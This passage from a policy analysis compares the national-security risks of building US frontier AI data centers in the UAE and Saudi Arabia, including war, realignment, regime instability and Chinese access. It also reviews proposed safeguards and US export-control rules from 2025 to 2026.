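Most of the analysts discussed so far focused on one or two dangers and did not compare them with the rest. In August 2026, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a project to compare the risks of building advanced AI data centers abroad. They opened with the Iranian strikes and used the 2025 deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to show what is at stake.

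### Four risks of building abroad

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the project's first paper, describes four risks. One is that a foreign intelligence service, an armed group or a disloyal employee could steal model weights, sabotage equipment or gain hidden access to the AI systems. Spies have targeted telecoms sites for decades, but an AI data center concentrates far more value in one building. Nvidia's H100 chip is small enough to smuggle, while the WSE-3, a much larger chip from the American company Cerebras, is far harder to steal.

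Foreign jurisdiction is a risk even if everyone obeys the law. A host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and close allies have such powers too. The company would keep its data center but lose some control over what happens inside.

The researchers also worry about long-term dependency. If much of America's AI industry relied on sites in another country, that country's government could use them as leverage in a dispute, and moving the work elsewhere would be slow and expensive.

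The strikes exposed the data centers' physical vulnerability. The researchers point out that no agreement with the host country can remove this danger. Even if the UAE promises not to cut off an American data center's electricity, Iran could still bomb the building.

Physical vulnerability corresponds to war, and dependency mostly to realignment. Compromise and foreign jurisdiction can cause losses without war, realignment or regime change. The researchers don't discuss regime change, although new rulers would inherit the old government's legal powers and leverage.

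Brookings doesn't rank the four threats. Its researchers promised to assess the likelihood and severity of different threats in later papers over nine months, or until about May 2027. None of those papers appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### The comparison with Taiwan

The Brookings researchers compare dependence on foreign data centers with dependence on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They call the analogy imperfect and doubt that data centers will ever be as concentrated as chipmaking. But they write that if training clusters that take years to replace were concentrated abroad, the United States might have to make new commitments to defend them.

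The Gulf's planned share supports their doubt. Humain's chief executive wants 6.6 GW of capacity by 2034, which would be 6% to 7% of the world's AI workload, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). On the same basis, the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would bring the combined share of Saudi Arabia and the UAE to about 12%. Losing a Gulf campus would also remove only the chips already there, and its owner could order more, whereas losing Taiwan's factories would cut off new chips for data centers everywhere, including those in Texas.

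The comparison with Taiwan understates the risk of seizure for data centers. Anyone who captured a chip factory would need foreign machines, materials and engineers to keep it running, while a government that seized a data center would have working computers from the first day. Aschenbrenner also thought data centers abroad were far more dangerous than chip factories abroad, and was content to have more factories in Japan and South Korea as long as the data centers were in the United States.

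The analogy is most useful for thinking about defence. American troops are already stationed near the Abu Dhabi campus, so a commitment to protect it could grow without a formal decision by Congress or the president.

### Which trigger comes first

Three more papers from 2025 help show what worried analysts before the war. Shortly before that year's deals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025) against leaving an essential technology to autocrats with growing ties to China. About a week later, they estimated how many chips would be too many in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025). That December, Collins and Bronk called Chinese customers' remote use of computing power "the key concern" in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in *AI Geoeconomics* (2025).

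The table compares sixteen assessments. It treats a trigger as leading if the author ranks it first or devotes the most argument to it, and an asterisk marks a ranking inferred from emphasis. "Chinese access" means that Chinese users or spies gain access to the chips or models. This can happen even if the host country stays loyal to the US, so it is separate from war, realignment and regime change. The table omits the nine congressional documents, all of which raise fears of Chinese access.

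| Assessment | Leading trigger | Other triggers | Outcome feared | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Realignment* | War | Theft of weights, seizure, leverage | No |
| CSIS on the UAE, January 2025 | Realignment* | None | A return to Chinese technology | No |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, May 2025 | Realignment* | None | Leaks to China, dependence on the hosts | No |
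| Just Security on the deals, 2025 | Realignment* | War, as a strain on budgets | Frozen payments, seizure | No |
| Egan, 2025 | Realignment* | None | Hosts that no longer need US partners | No |
| Chavez, October 2025 | None (weak supervision)* | None | Gradual loss of US oversight | No |
| Collins and Bronk, December 2025 | None (Chinese access) | None | Chinese models trained on US chips | No |
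| CSIS on compute and oil, early 2026 | War* | Realignment | Damage, interruption, dependence | No |
| DGA Group, March 2026 | War* | None | Damage, weaker investment | No, but "manageable" |
| Alexander for the Baker Institute, April 2026 | War* | None | Loss of confidence | No |
| Soliman, May 2026 | War* | None | Hesitation by US companies | No |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, June 2026 | War* | Realignment | Lower value, host leverage | No, two scenarios |
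| Responsible Statecraft, 2026 | War* | Realignment | Attacks on sites tied to the US military | No |
| Farsakh, 2026 | Realignment, caused by war* | War | Gulf money going elsewhere | No |
| Just Security on the UAE rule, 2026 | None (Chinese access)* | Realignment | China using US chips, Emirati influence | No |
| Brookings, August 2026 | No ranking | War, realignment | All four risks above | Promised |

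Realignment ranked first in five of the eight assessments written before the strikes, and war in one. War ranked first in five of the eight written afterwards. Regime instability doesn't appear in the table, even as a secondary trigger. None of the assessments includes a probability.

These counts are only a rough guide, because other readers might classify some of the assessments differently and the assessments address different questions. DGA advises companies, which lose money when a missile hits their building but may lose none when a spy copies a model. Analysts of competition with China worry more about leaks than about the loss of a site. The article in War on the Rocks, for example, warned that Gulf data centers could become "single points of failure or, worse, conduits for adversaries".

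"Realignment" also covers very different degrees of hostility. Collins and Bronk describe a case that shows how realignment could end in a change of ownership. In 1941 the United States wanted to remove German influence from Latin American airlines. Over about nine months, American officials helped Bolivia's government nationalise a German-founded airline at a fair market price, replace its German managers and pay for more aircraft, while a subsidiary of Pan American took over its routes.

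Collins and Bronk use this story to argue that Washington should keep Chinese companies out of data centers. But a rival could use the same method against American companies. A Gulf government that wanted to side with China instead could buy out the American owner at a fair price and hire Chinese operators. The owner would be compensated, but the United States would lose the site. China would eventually need to supply replacement chips, which it can't yet do on the necessary scale.

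Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's second article comes closest to measuring severity. They considered exports of tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 would put Gulf companies on track to build data centers as large as those used by leading American labs. More than a million for one company could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

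Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count one GB200 chip as about 2.5 H100s. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, with about 100,000 chips at least as powerful as the GB200, would therefore equal about 250,000 H100s, and the full gigawatt about 1.25 million. If the UAE seized the first phase, it would still be below their lower threshold, but seizing the finished Stargate UAE would put it above the higher one. They set these thresholds for chips that Gulf companies control and for 2027, so the thresholds will need to rise as American clusters grow. They also thought it "would not be straightforward" for a government to nationalise separate data centers and combine them.

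### What anyone has written about regime instability

No published assessment of Gulf computing appears to analyse a coup, a contested succession or the collapse of a host government, though some use similar words for other things. Computer Weekly's *How geopolitical instability could reshape Gulf datacentre investments and sovereign AI strategies* uses "instability" to mean regional conflict. The regime in Phenomenal World's phrase "war of regime change" is Iran's. Alexander considered how serious instability in Iran would affect investors' confidence, but not how instability in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi would.

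Most authors who discuss the Gulf's political systems see them as an advantage. Alexander lists quick and bold decisions by highly centralised monarchies among the region's main strengths. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, credits the UAE's rise in AI partly to state coordination and long-term planning. Both accounts help explain why construction is fast, but neither examines the plans' dependence on a few men staying in power.

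The closest published discussion of regime change is the Congressional Research Service's general report on the UAE, which describes the political system as stable. Because Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, a quarrel within the ruling family could spread to the company even if the state remained intact. OpenAI and Oracle might then receive conflicting orders from people who each claimed to represent their landlord.

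Past successions give a rough idea of the odds of an irregular change of ruler. The Saudi royal family deposed King Saud in 1964, and a nephew assassinated his successor, Faisal, in 1975. In Abu Dhabi, the ruling family replaced Sheikh Shakhbut with his brother Zayed in 1966. Neither place had an irregular change of ruler from 1976 to 2025. Those 100 combined years are statistically compatible with a yearly chance in each place of anywhere from almost zero to about 3%. A yearly chance of 1% implies an 11% chance of at least one such change during a site's first twelve years, and a yearly chance of 3% implies 31%.

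The Americans would not necessarily lose their data centers after an irregular change of ruler. In all three historical cases the new ruler came from the same family, and the change did not by itself drive out the foreign oil companies. If one change in ten led to the loss of a site, even a 3% yearly chance of a change would mean only a 0.3% yearly chance of loss. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and none of the three cases was a revolution or civil war, which would be much more dangerous for foreign property.

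### Why country-risk ratings don't fill the gap

Credit ratings, stability indices and insurance prices give some indication of political risk in the two countries, but none measures the chance of seizure.

A sovereign credit rating is an opinion on whether a government will repay its debts. At the start of 2025, Moody's rated the UAE Aa2 and Saudi Arabia Aa3, its third- and fourth-highest grades. But a government can repay every bond and still take over a foreign company's property. Saudi Arabia gradually bought out Aramco's American owners between 1973 and 1980, without a change of regime or a break with Washington.

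The World Bank's political stability index combines surveys and expert opinions on the likelihood of political unrest and violence, including terrorism. For years it has placed the UAE well above Saudi Arabia. The index is relevant to the risk of a coup or an uprising, but it could mislead someone worried about the government seizing a data center, because a secure ruler with no parliament to restrain him may be better placed to do that than a weak one.

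Insurers come closer to pricing the risk of a government decree, because some sell cover against expropriation. But the steep price rise after the Iranian strikes was for cover against damage from war and terrorism. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion site that a $5,000 drone could destroy, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). Constellation sells electricity in the United States, so Dominguez benefits if companies build there, and one drone is unlikely to destroy a whole campus. His question is also about drones, so it doesn't help to price the risk of a decree.

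Even a published price for expropriation cover might not measure expropriation risk alone. Mehdi Paryavi, head of the International Data Center Authority, told Computer Weekly that the war would add a "new premium" to investment in the Gulf. The magazine also reports that investors tend to judge the region as a whole. A higher price for cover in Riyadh might therefore reflect missiles aimed at Abu Dhabi.

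### Three explanations for the silence

None of the assessments argues that regime change is too unlikely to discuss, though that is the simplest explanation for leaving it out. The quiet fifty years since 1975 and the Congressional Research Service's judgement would support that argument. But several assessments discuss seizure at length, although no government is known to have seized an AI data center, so rarity alone does not explain the omission.

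Another possibility is that think tanks avoid speculating about a palace coup because they don't want to offend Gulf governments or lose invitations to visit. Some of them have ties to the UAE. Its embassy in Washington supports the Atlantic Council center that published Ray and colleagues' report, though for other work. The embassy also sponsored a visit in December 2025 that the Middle East Institute organised, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025).

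Companies with business in the region also fund some of this research. Google paid for the Atlantic Council report, and its charitable arm, Google.org, funds the Brookings project. Winston Ma notes in a Semafor column that Google's cloud business has a $10 billion partnership with the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Despite the funding, Brookings researchers have criticised such deals, listing leverage by host governments among their main concerns.

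Even authors who are openly hostile to the Gulf's rulers don't discuss succession, so fear of losing invitations can't explain the omission. Aschenbrenner called the region's dictatorships "capricious". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accused both states of spying on American citizens and wrote of "brutal and corrupt Middle Eastern dictators".

The third explanation, that most authors were thinking about China, has the best direct evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's writer supports controls on chip exports to China and had "no illusions" about why the embassy invited someone with those views. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble* names the risks as smuggling, rerouted shipments and misuse by authoritarian governments. The Cipher Brief likewise described the dispute over the deals as mainly about a "backdoor" for China. Authors concerned mainly with China naturally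 study G42's investors and customers and pay less attention to who will rule Abu Dhabi in 2040.

This explanation fits technology analysts better than Middle East specialists. Yacoubian, Farsakh, Soliman and Alexander, who are among those specialists, did not write mainly about China, and their silence probably has more to do with a belief that the monarchies are secure. If so, technology analysts have left the subject to regional experts who see no pressing reason to take it up.

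### What changed after March 2026

Some of the shift towards ranking war higher was a reasonable response to new evidence. In June 2025, after the United States bombed Iran's enrichment site at Fordow, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. DGA Group describes that attack as almost entirely symbolic and designed to limit casualties. An investor could reasonably have concluded that Iran would avoid causing serious damage in the Gulf. But in March 2026 Iran hit three commercial data centers, and DGA wrote that the old pattern had "clearly changed".

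The strikes also showed that one attack can defeat Amazon's system of separate zones. Analysts could not have learned this from the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities. In April, *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom* (2026) described AI infrastructure as a target in its own right.

The danger of an attack was already publicly known when most of the 2025 assessments appeared, but hardly any of them discussed it. The two articles Winter-Levy wrote with Phillips-Robins in May 2025 don't mention an attack on a data center. He then warned about drones in the Washington Post before the war, so the strikes did not prompt his change in emphasis. His 2026 paper with Phillips-Robins and Tawil estimates the cost of a long conflict. Most other authors apparently treated the subject as important only once it was in the news.

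The shift also partly reflects a change in who was writing. Few analysts published both before and after the strikes, and many of the later assessments came from investment advisers and regional specialists, who would probably have written about war anyway. Analysts who had concentrated on China mostly continued to do so. Feldman (September 2026) warned in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can simply rent a server next to an American one. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) still framed partnerships abroad as part of the competition with China in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*.

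The strikes are hard to turn into a probability. Amazon's Bahrain region opened in 2019 and has been attacked in one of its eight calendar years, which suggests a yearly chance of about 12%. The same count at the end of 2025 would have given zero. Neither number is a good forecast, because the next attack depends on whether the United States and Iran resume fighting, and one war gives little information about that.

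The strikes are not evidence that realignment or a coup has become less likely, so analysts have no reason to give those triggers less attention. War may even make realignment more likely, as Farsakh argued. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran's threats were aimed at "the heart of the U.S.-Gulf relationship".

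## The safeguards proposed, and what became of them

The safeguards analysts proposed mostly depended on which danger worried them. Those worried about China wanted conditions on chip exports and wanted American companies to run the machines. After the Iranian strikes, others asked for air defences and spare capacity elsewhere. Only a few of these measures help against all three triggers.

### Conditions on the chips

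The Commerce Department can use export licences as a safeguard in two ways, though neither protects a building from missiles. It can attach conditions, such as guards, customer checks and regular reports, that make it harder for Chinese users or spies to reach the chips. It can also approve the chips in batches, which discourages the host country from realigning because it would lose the later batches.

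The American Security Project argues in *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* that the requirements in the Gulf deals are unclear and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, is short of money to enforce them. The bureau laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget. The think tank wants Congress to raise that budget from $171 million to about $303 million.

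The Middle East Institute wants Commerce to publish its requirements so that companies can invest with more certainty. It also asks for a fixed delivery timetable, which would make delivering in batches less useful as a safeguard, because an official who has promised a delivery date can't easily hold back a shipment while questioning the host.

### American companies as operators

Export controls work best before delivery. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the US might still exert control afterwards, through the company that runs the data center. International law usually gives a government authority over what happens on its territory, so Abu Dhabi has jurisdiction over a campus there. But a government can also claim authority over its own nationals abroad, including companies. Washington could therefore order an American operator to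 keep records of its customers, check what they are doing or cut one of them off.

To see how widely this lever might apply, the researchers searched 193 countries for data-center projects. They found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a known value of about $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the value. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5%.

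The researchers combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government has some legal claim over 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

The 76% figure is rough. Some 36% of the value abroad has no identified operator, and if American companies run all of it, the total would rise to 93%. The figure could also be too high, because China publishes little about its data centers. The estimate uses money as a proxy for computing power, and data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf deals.

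A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate with the host governments, which have claims of their own. An American operator can refuse to serve a Chinese customer if the host doesn't object, but a host that does object controls the electricity, the police and the visas of the operator's staff. Operators are therefore a good safeguard against a dishonest tenant but a much weaker one against the host government.

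The lever also works only if the operator is American. OpenAI and Oracle are to run Stargate UAE, but the Saudi company Humain was to run the systems it bought from Nvidia. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where the researchers found both American and Chinese operators.

### Data embassies

In a data embassy, the host country agrees that foreign law will govern certain data on its soil. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty that protects the servers from search, much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. In 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would offer similar arrangements to foreign governments and companies.

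Model weights are data, so such an agreement could cover them. If a Saudi court or ministry demanded access to an American company's files, the company could point to a promise by the Saudi state. The agreement might also keep an ordinary dispute from becoming a test of loyalty between Riyadh and Washington.

Some governments promise foreign customers of their data centers that their data will stay under their own country's law. This protects customers only if the government honors the promise, and it doesn't protect the data centers from attack in a war. Bahrain made this promise in a 2018 law, and Iranian drones later damaged Amazon's site there.

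### Limits on what goes abroad

Limits on computing abroad reduce what the United States would lose in an attack or a seizure, though they don't prevent either. Representative John Moolenaar proposed percentage limits in 2025, and Egan wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies.

The Biden administration had already written limits into regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* put new controls on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private). According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the framework also capped most countries at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip power, for 2025 to 2027. A government that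 made security commitments could get up to twice that.

The basic cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the doubled cap to roughly 100,000. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will hold the equivalent of about 250,000, two and a half times the doubled cap. Approved data-center operators, however, would have had separate allowances. The Trump administration dropped the rule and has published no other ceiling for the UAE.

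A limit for each country also works better against some triggers than others. Moolenaar's 10% limit on frontier training in any country without a US defence treaty would reduce the damage if one government changed sides. But the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar could together host 30%, all of it within range of the same Iranian missiles. A limit meant to reduce losses in a war would have to apply to the region as a whole.

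Keeping the newest weights in the United States helps protect them from spies and hostile rulers, who would find only an older model on the machines in the Gulf. But Gulf customers would get a weaker product or have to wait for answers from servers abroad. Companies short of electricity in Virginia will also be tempted to make exceptions. Egan suggests reducing the pressure from partner countries by giving them useful AI applications, so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own.

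### Hardening, backup and insurance

Yasir Atalan, a researcher at CSIS, made the fullest proposal for wartime in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, an article for AGSI. He points out that Amazon designed its physical security mainly to keep intruders out, not to withstand drones. He wants electronic jamming, layered defences against drones, stronger power and cooling systems, better fire suppression and protected cable routes. He also wants Gulf governments to class AI campuses, cable landing stations and the power systems behind them as a single kind of critical infrastructure. That would bring national risk assessments, security standards and emergency plans, as it does for ports and airports.

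Another safeguard is to spread a campus over several sites, which makes small losses more likely but a total loss much less likely. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a war, independently of the others. A single 5 GW campus then has a 10% chance of total loss. Five 1 GW sites have a 41% chance of losing at least one, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all five. The expected loss is half a gigawatt in both cases. However, an enemy could attack all five sites on the same night, in which case the losses might not be independent.

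Atalan's most original idea is that the Gulf states' data centers should back one another up. If an attack stopped Amazon's services in the UAE, data centers in Saudi Arabia or Qatar would take over the work. The Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Arab monarchies, could prepare by rehearsing the switch and agreeing on common rules for classifying data.

His own account of the war is the best argument against relying on this. Iran damaged Amazon sites in both the UAE and Bahrain in March, and a strike in April damaged the Bahrain operation again. A Dubai bank with its only backup in Bahrain would have been in serious trouble. The Saudi and Emirati governments also backed rival forces in Yemen, so neither may want its ministries to depend on the other's servers.

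Atalan also recommends backup in the United States, India, Singapore, Turkey and parts of Europe, which is the stronger half of the plan. He reports that Indian data-center companies received inquiries for up to 500 MW within a couple of weeks. Those inquiries may not lead to contracts, but 500 MW is two and a half times the capacity G42 has finished in Abu Dhabi.

War-risk insurance only pays the owner after a loss, so it can keep a developer solvent but can't restore the United States' computing capacity. By April, the available cover was tiny compared with the cost of a large site. Losses from a host government's decree usually require separate expropriation cover. A government could insure sites that private insurers refuse, but its taxpayers would bear the risk.

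The table shows how the safeguards match the triggers.

| Safeguard | War | Realignment | Regime instability | Needs the host's continuing consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | No help | Limit misuse | Little help | Yes, for inspections |
| Chips in batches | No help | Discourage it | Stop new supplies | No |
| American operators | No help | Limit misuse | May protect data in the first hours | Yes, to stay on site |
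| Data embassy | No help | Helps in legal disputes | Little help | Yes |
| Limits on computing abroad | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss | No |
| Newest weights kept at home | Little help | Protects the best models | Protects the best models | No |
| Hardening and air defence | Help | No help | May help the new rulers | Yes |
| Dispersal within the country | Reduces the worst loss | Little help | Little help | Yes |
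| Backup in another Gulf state | Some help | Helps if that state stays friendly | Helps if that state stays stable | Yes, from the second state |
| Backup outside the region | Helps | Helps | Helps | No |
| Insurance | Pays for part of the damage | Pays only with expropriation cover | Depends on the policy | No |

### After a hostile change of government

Suppose that in 2029 a faction hostile to the United States takes power in Abu Dhabi and sends soldiers to Stargate UAE. By then the site's full gigawatt of capacity is running, G42 owns the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle operate them.

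The operators' engineers in the United States could delete the model weights remotely without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi, as long as the network was still working. If soldiers cut the cables first, the weights would be safe only if the operators had encrypted them and kept the keys elsewhere. After that, American law would still bind OpenAI and Oracle, but it would not stop anyone at the site who was willing to ignore it.

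Washington could stop further deliveries almost at once, because the Commerce Department can change export rules without a notice period. Its July 2026 rule took effect four days before it was published. Commerce would need to act quickly, because that rule lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive AI chips without a licence. The approval has no expiry date, and the new rulers would control those agencies. Commerce could also blacklist particular bodies, since its controls on dangerous users and uses still apply to approved recipients, according to Morgan Lewis.

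The new rulers would keep the chips they had but might struggle to use them. Only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers studied in the country, according to an estimate cited by Just Security, and many of the others could leave. Replacement parts and chips would have to come from smugglers or China.

Several protections would fail because they depended on the old government. American inspectors could no longer visit, and nobody would send the reports that a licence required. The treaty establishing a data embassy would normally survive a change of rulers, but enforcing it would require the cooperation of the people who had seized the building. The new government would also command the Emirati air defences. Interceptors, blast-resistant walls and underground halls would then make the campus harder for the United States to retake or destroy.

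Measures taken outside the country beforehand would hold up best. The new government could not seize models that had never left America, and customers with copies in Finland or India could carry on. An insurer in London would still have to pay claims covered by the policy. US courts would also have jurisdiction over G42's American data centers, though a faction that had just overthrown G42's owner might not care what happened to them.

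The same case looks much less serious if the government only drifts towards China. Abu Dhabi would then still want new chips, a good reputation and its investments in America, so shipping chips in batches and using contracts would still restrain it.

### The licences of November 2025

The first large approvals were conditional and came in batches. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not specify. The department said it was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still under discussion when it announced the approvals.

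Business Recorder valued 35,000 Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, at about $1 billion. Both buyers had wanted far more chips. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, of which its licence covered about 6%.

The system slowed chip deliveries. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026. It is harder to tell whether the system improved security. The security conditions were secret, so outsiders couldn't check them. The department also reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges, so it was using the chips to bargain for money as well.

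### The rule of July 2026

Commerce largely gave up this system for the UAE in a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, and appeared in print four days later. Many accounts describe the rule as ending the licence requirement for AI chips. The text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) is narrower. It moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, but keeps the licence requirement for AI chips and exempts a list of recipients:

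| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | Not applicable |
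| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. A company can apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule gives the Pentagon no part in that decision and sets no maximum number of chips.

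The most important remaining safeguard is the April 6 expiry date on G42's approval. According to Commerce's explanation, G42 and Core42 will have to reapply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define that phrase. An American holding company, a majority of American shareholders and an American board would each give Washington a very different amount of control. A note in the rule's list is stricter than Commerce's explanation, because under it the approval lapses on April 6 whatever G42 has done, unless the department announces otherwise. If the administration becomes unhappy with G42 before then, it can end the approval by doing nothing.

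The administration cited the UAE's defence partnership, its help against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praised the country's own export controls and noted that an American export-control officer is stationed there. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

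The Just Security article argued that the rule gave G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. It found no new Emirati security commitment and no visible concession on China or Russia. The reaffirmed investment promise supports this complaint, because the UAE had already made it in May 2025. The article also warned that Washington had relied on licences to limit Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers. Two of the people who wrote it had worked on Carnegie's model, so it isn't an independent second opinion on the Gulf.

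The critique is right about the lost conditions but makes the change sound more permanent than it is, since G42 has free access for only 270 days. The American companies on the list are also less worrying recipients, because they remain under US law and have their own reasons to protect their models. The open-ended approval for the Emirati armed forces deserved more attention than it got.

Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, replied to critics that raising the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company gained directly from the rule. Democrats in Congress objected to it.

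### The return of some controls

In November 2026 Commerce partly closed the gap Just Security had described. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The July approvals don't override restrictions that, like this one, depend on what a data center does with the chips, so it probably applies to G42 as well.

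*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centers have to investigate their own customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership. An honest operator will now turn away a Chinese company that applies under its own name. A shell company in Dubai with a hidden Chinese owner is harder to identify, and a Gulf operator that wants the revenue has little reason to look closely. The rule also does not stop a host government from taking the chips for itself.

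### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE is doing more to defend against attack than it did before the war, while export controls have loosened. Four of the six people who described the redesign of the 5 GW campus to Reuters in September 2026 expected a network of data centers across the country, according to the story in The Straits Times. Three sources said the new design included electronic jamming as well as interceptors.

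Officials were also considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but there are mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and east. Data centers in caves and old bunkers in the United States, China and Europe show that this is possible. But an underground hall still has to release heat, so some cooling equipment would probably stay exposed.

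Moving military data into mountains could also make commercial sites a less obvious target, if Iran believed that the work had really moved.

The redesign will protect the first phase least. Reuters' sources expected that phase to stay where it is, near an air base that Iran has already targeted, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Keeping it there makes sense because buildings are already standing, but it leaves the only nearly finished part of the campus in the most dangerous place. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan.

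Dispersal makes one huge training run harder, which suits Egan's aim of keeping frontier training in the United States. But it would also give inspectors more buildings to visit, some of them underground.

### Where Saudi Arabia stands

Saudi Arabia has not received the same upgrade. Humain and other Saudi buyers still need licences for advanced AI chips, and the November 2026 rule wrote that requirement back into the regulations for Saudi Arabia's country group. The conditions and batches that the US government has mostly abandoned in Abu Dhabi therefore still apply to Saudi buyers.

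Licence limits have not been Humain's main problem so far. The state loan it received in November 2026 will pay for about 25 MW of chips. At the Middle East Institute's ratio of 500 chips per megawatt, that is about 12,500 chips, roughly a third of what the 2025 licence allowed. Humain's larger plans would need more approvals. The 84 MW it added to its agreement with Nvidia in October would take about 42,000 chips, more than the 2025 licence allowed in total.

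Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same terms as the UAE, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring one Gulf partner. Morgan Lewis thinks the UAE rule will be the template for other countries in the region. If so, Saudi Arabia could get a list of approved companies that includes Humain and might also have an expiry date. Such a list would serve Washington less well in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, because Humain runs many of its own machines and the licence is often the only control the United States has over them.
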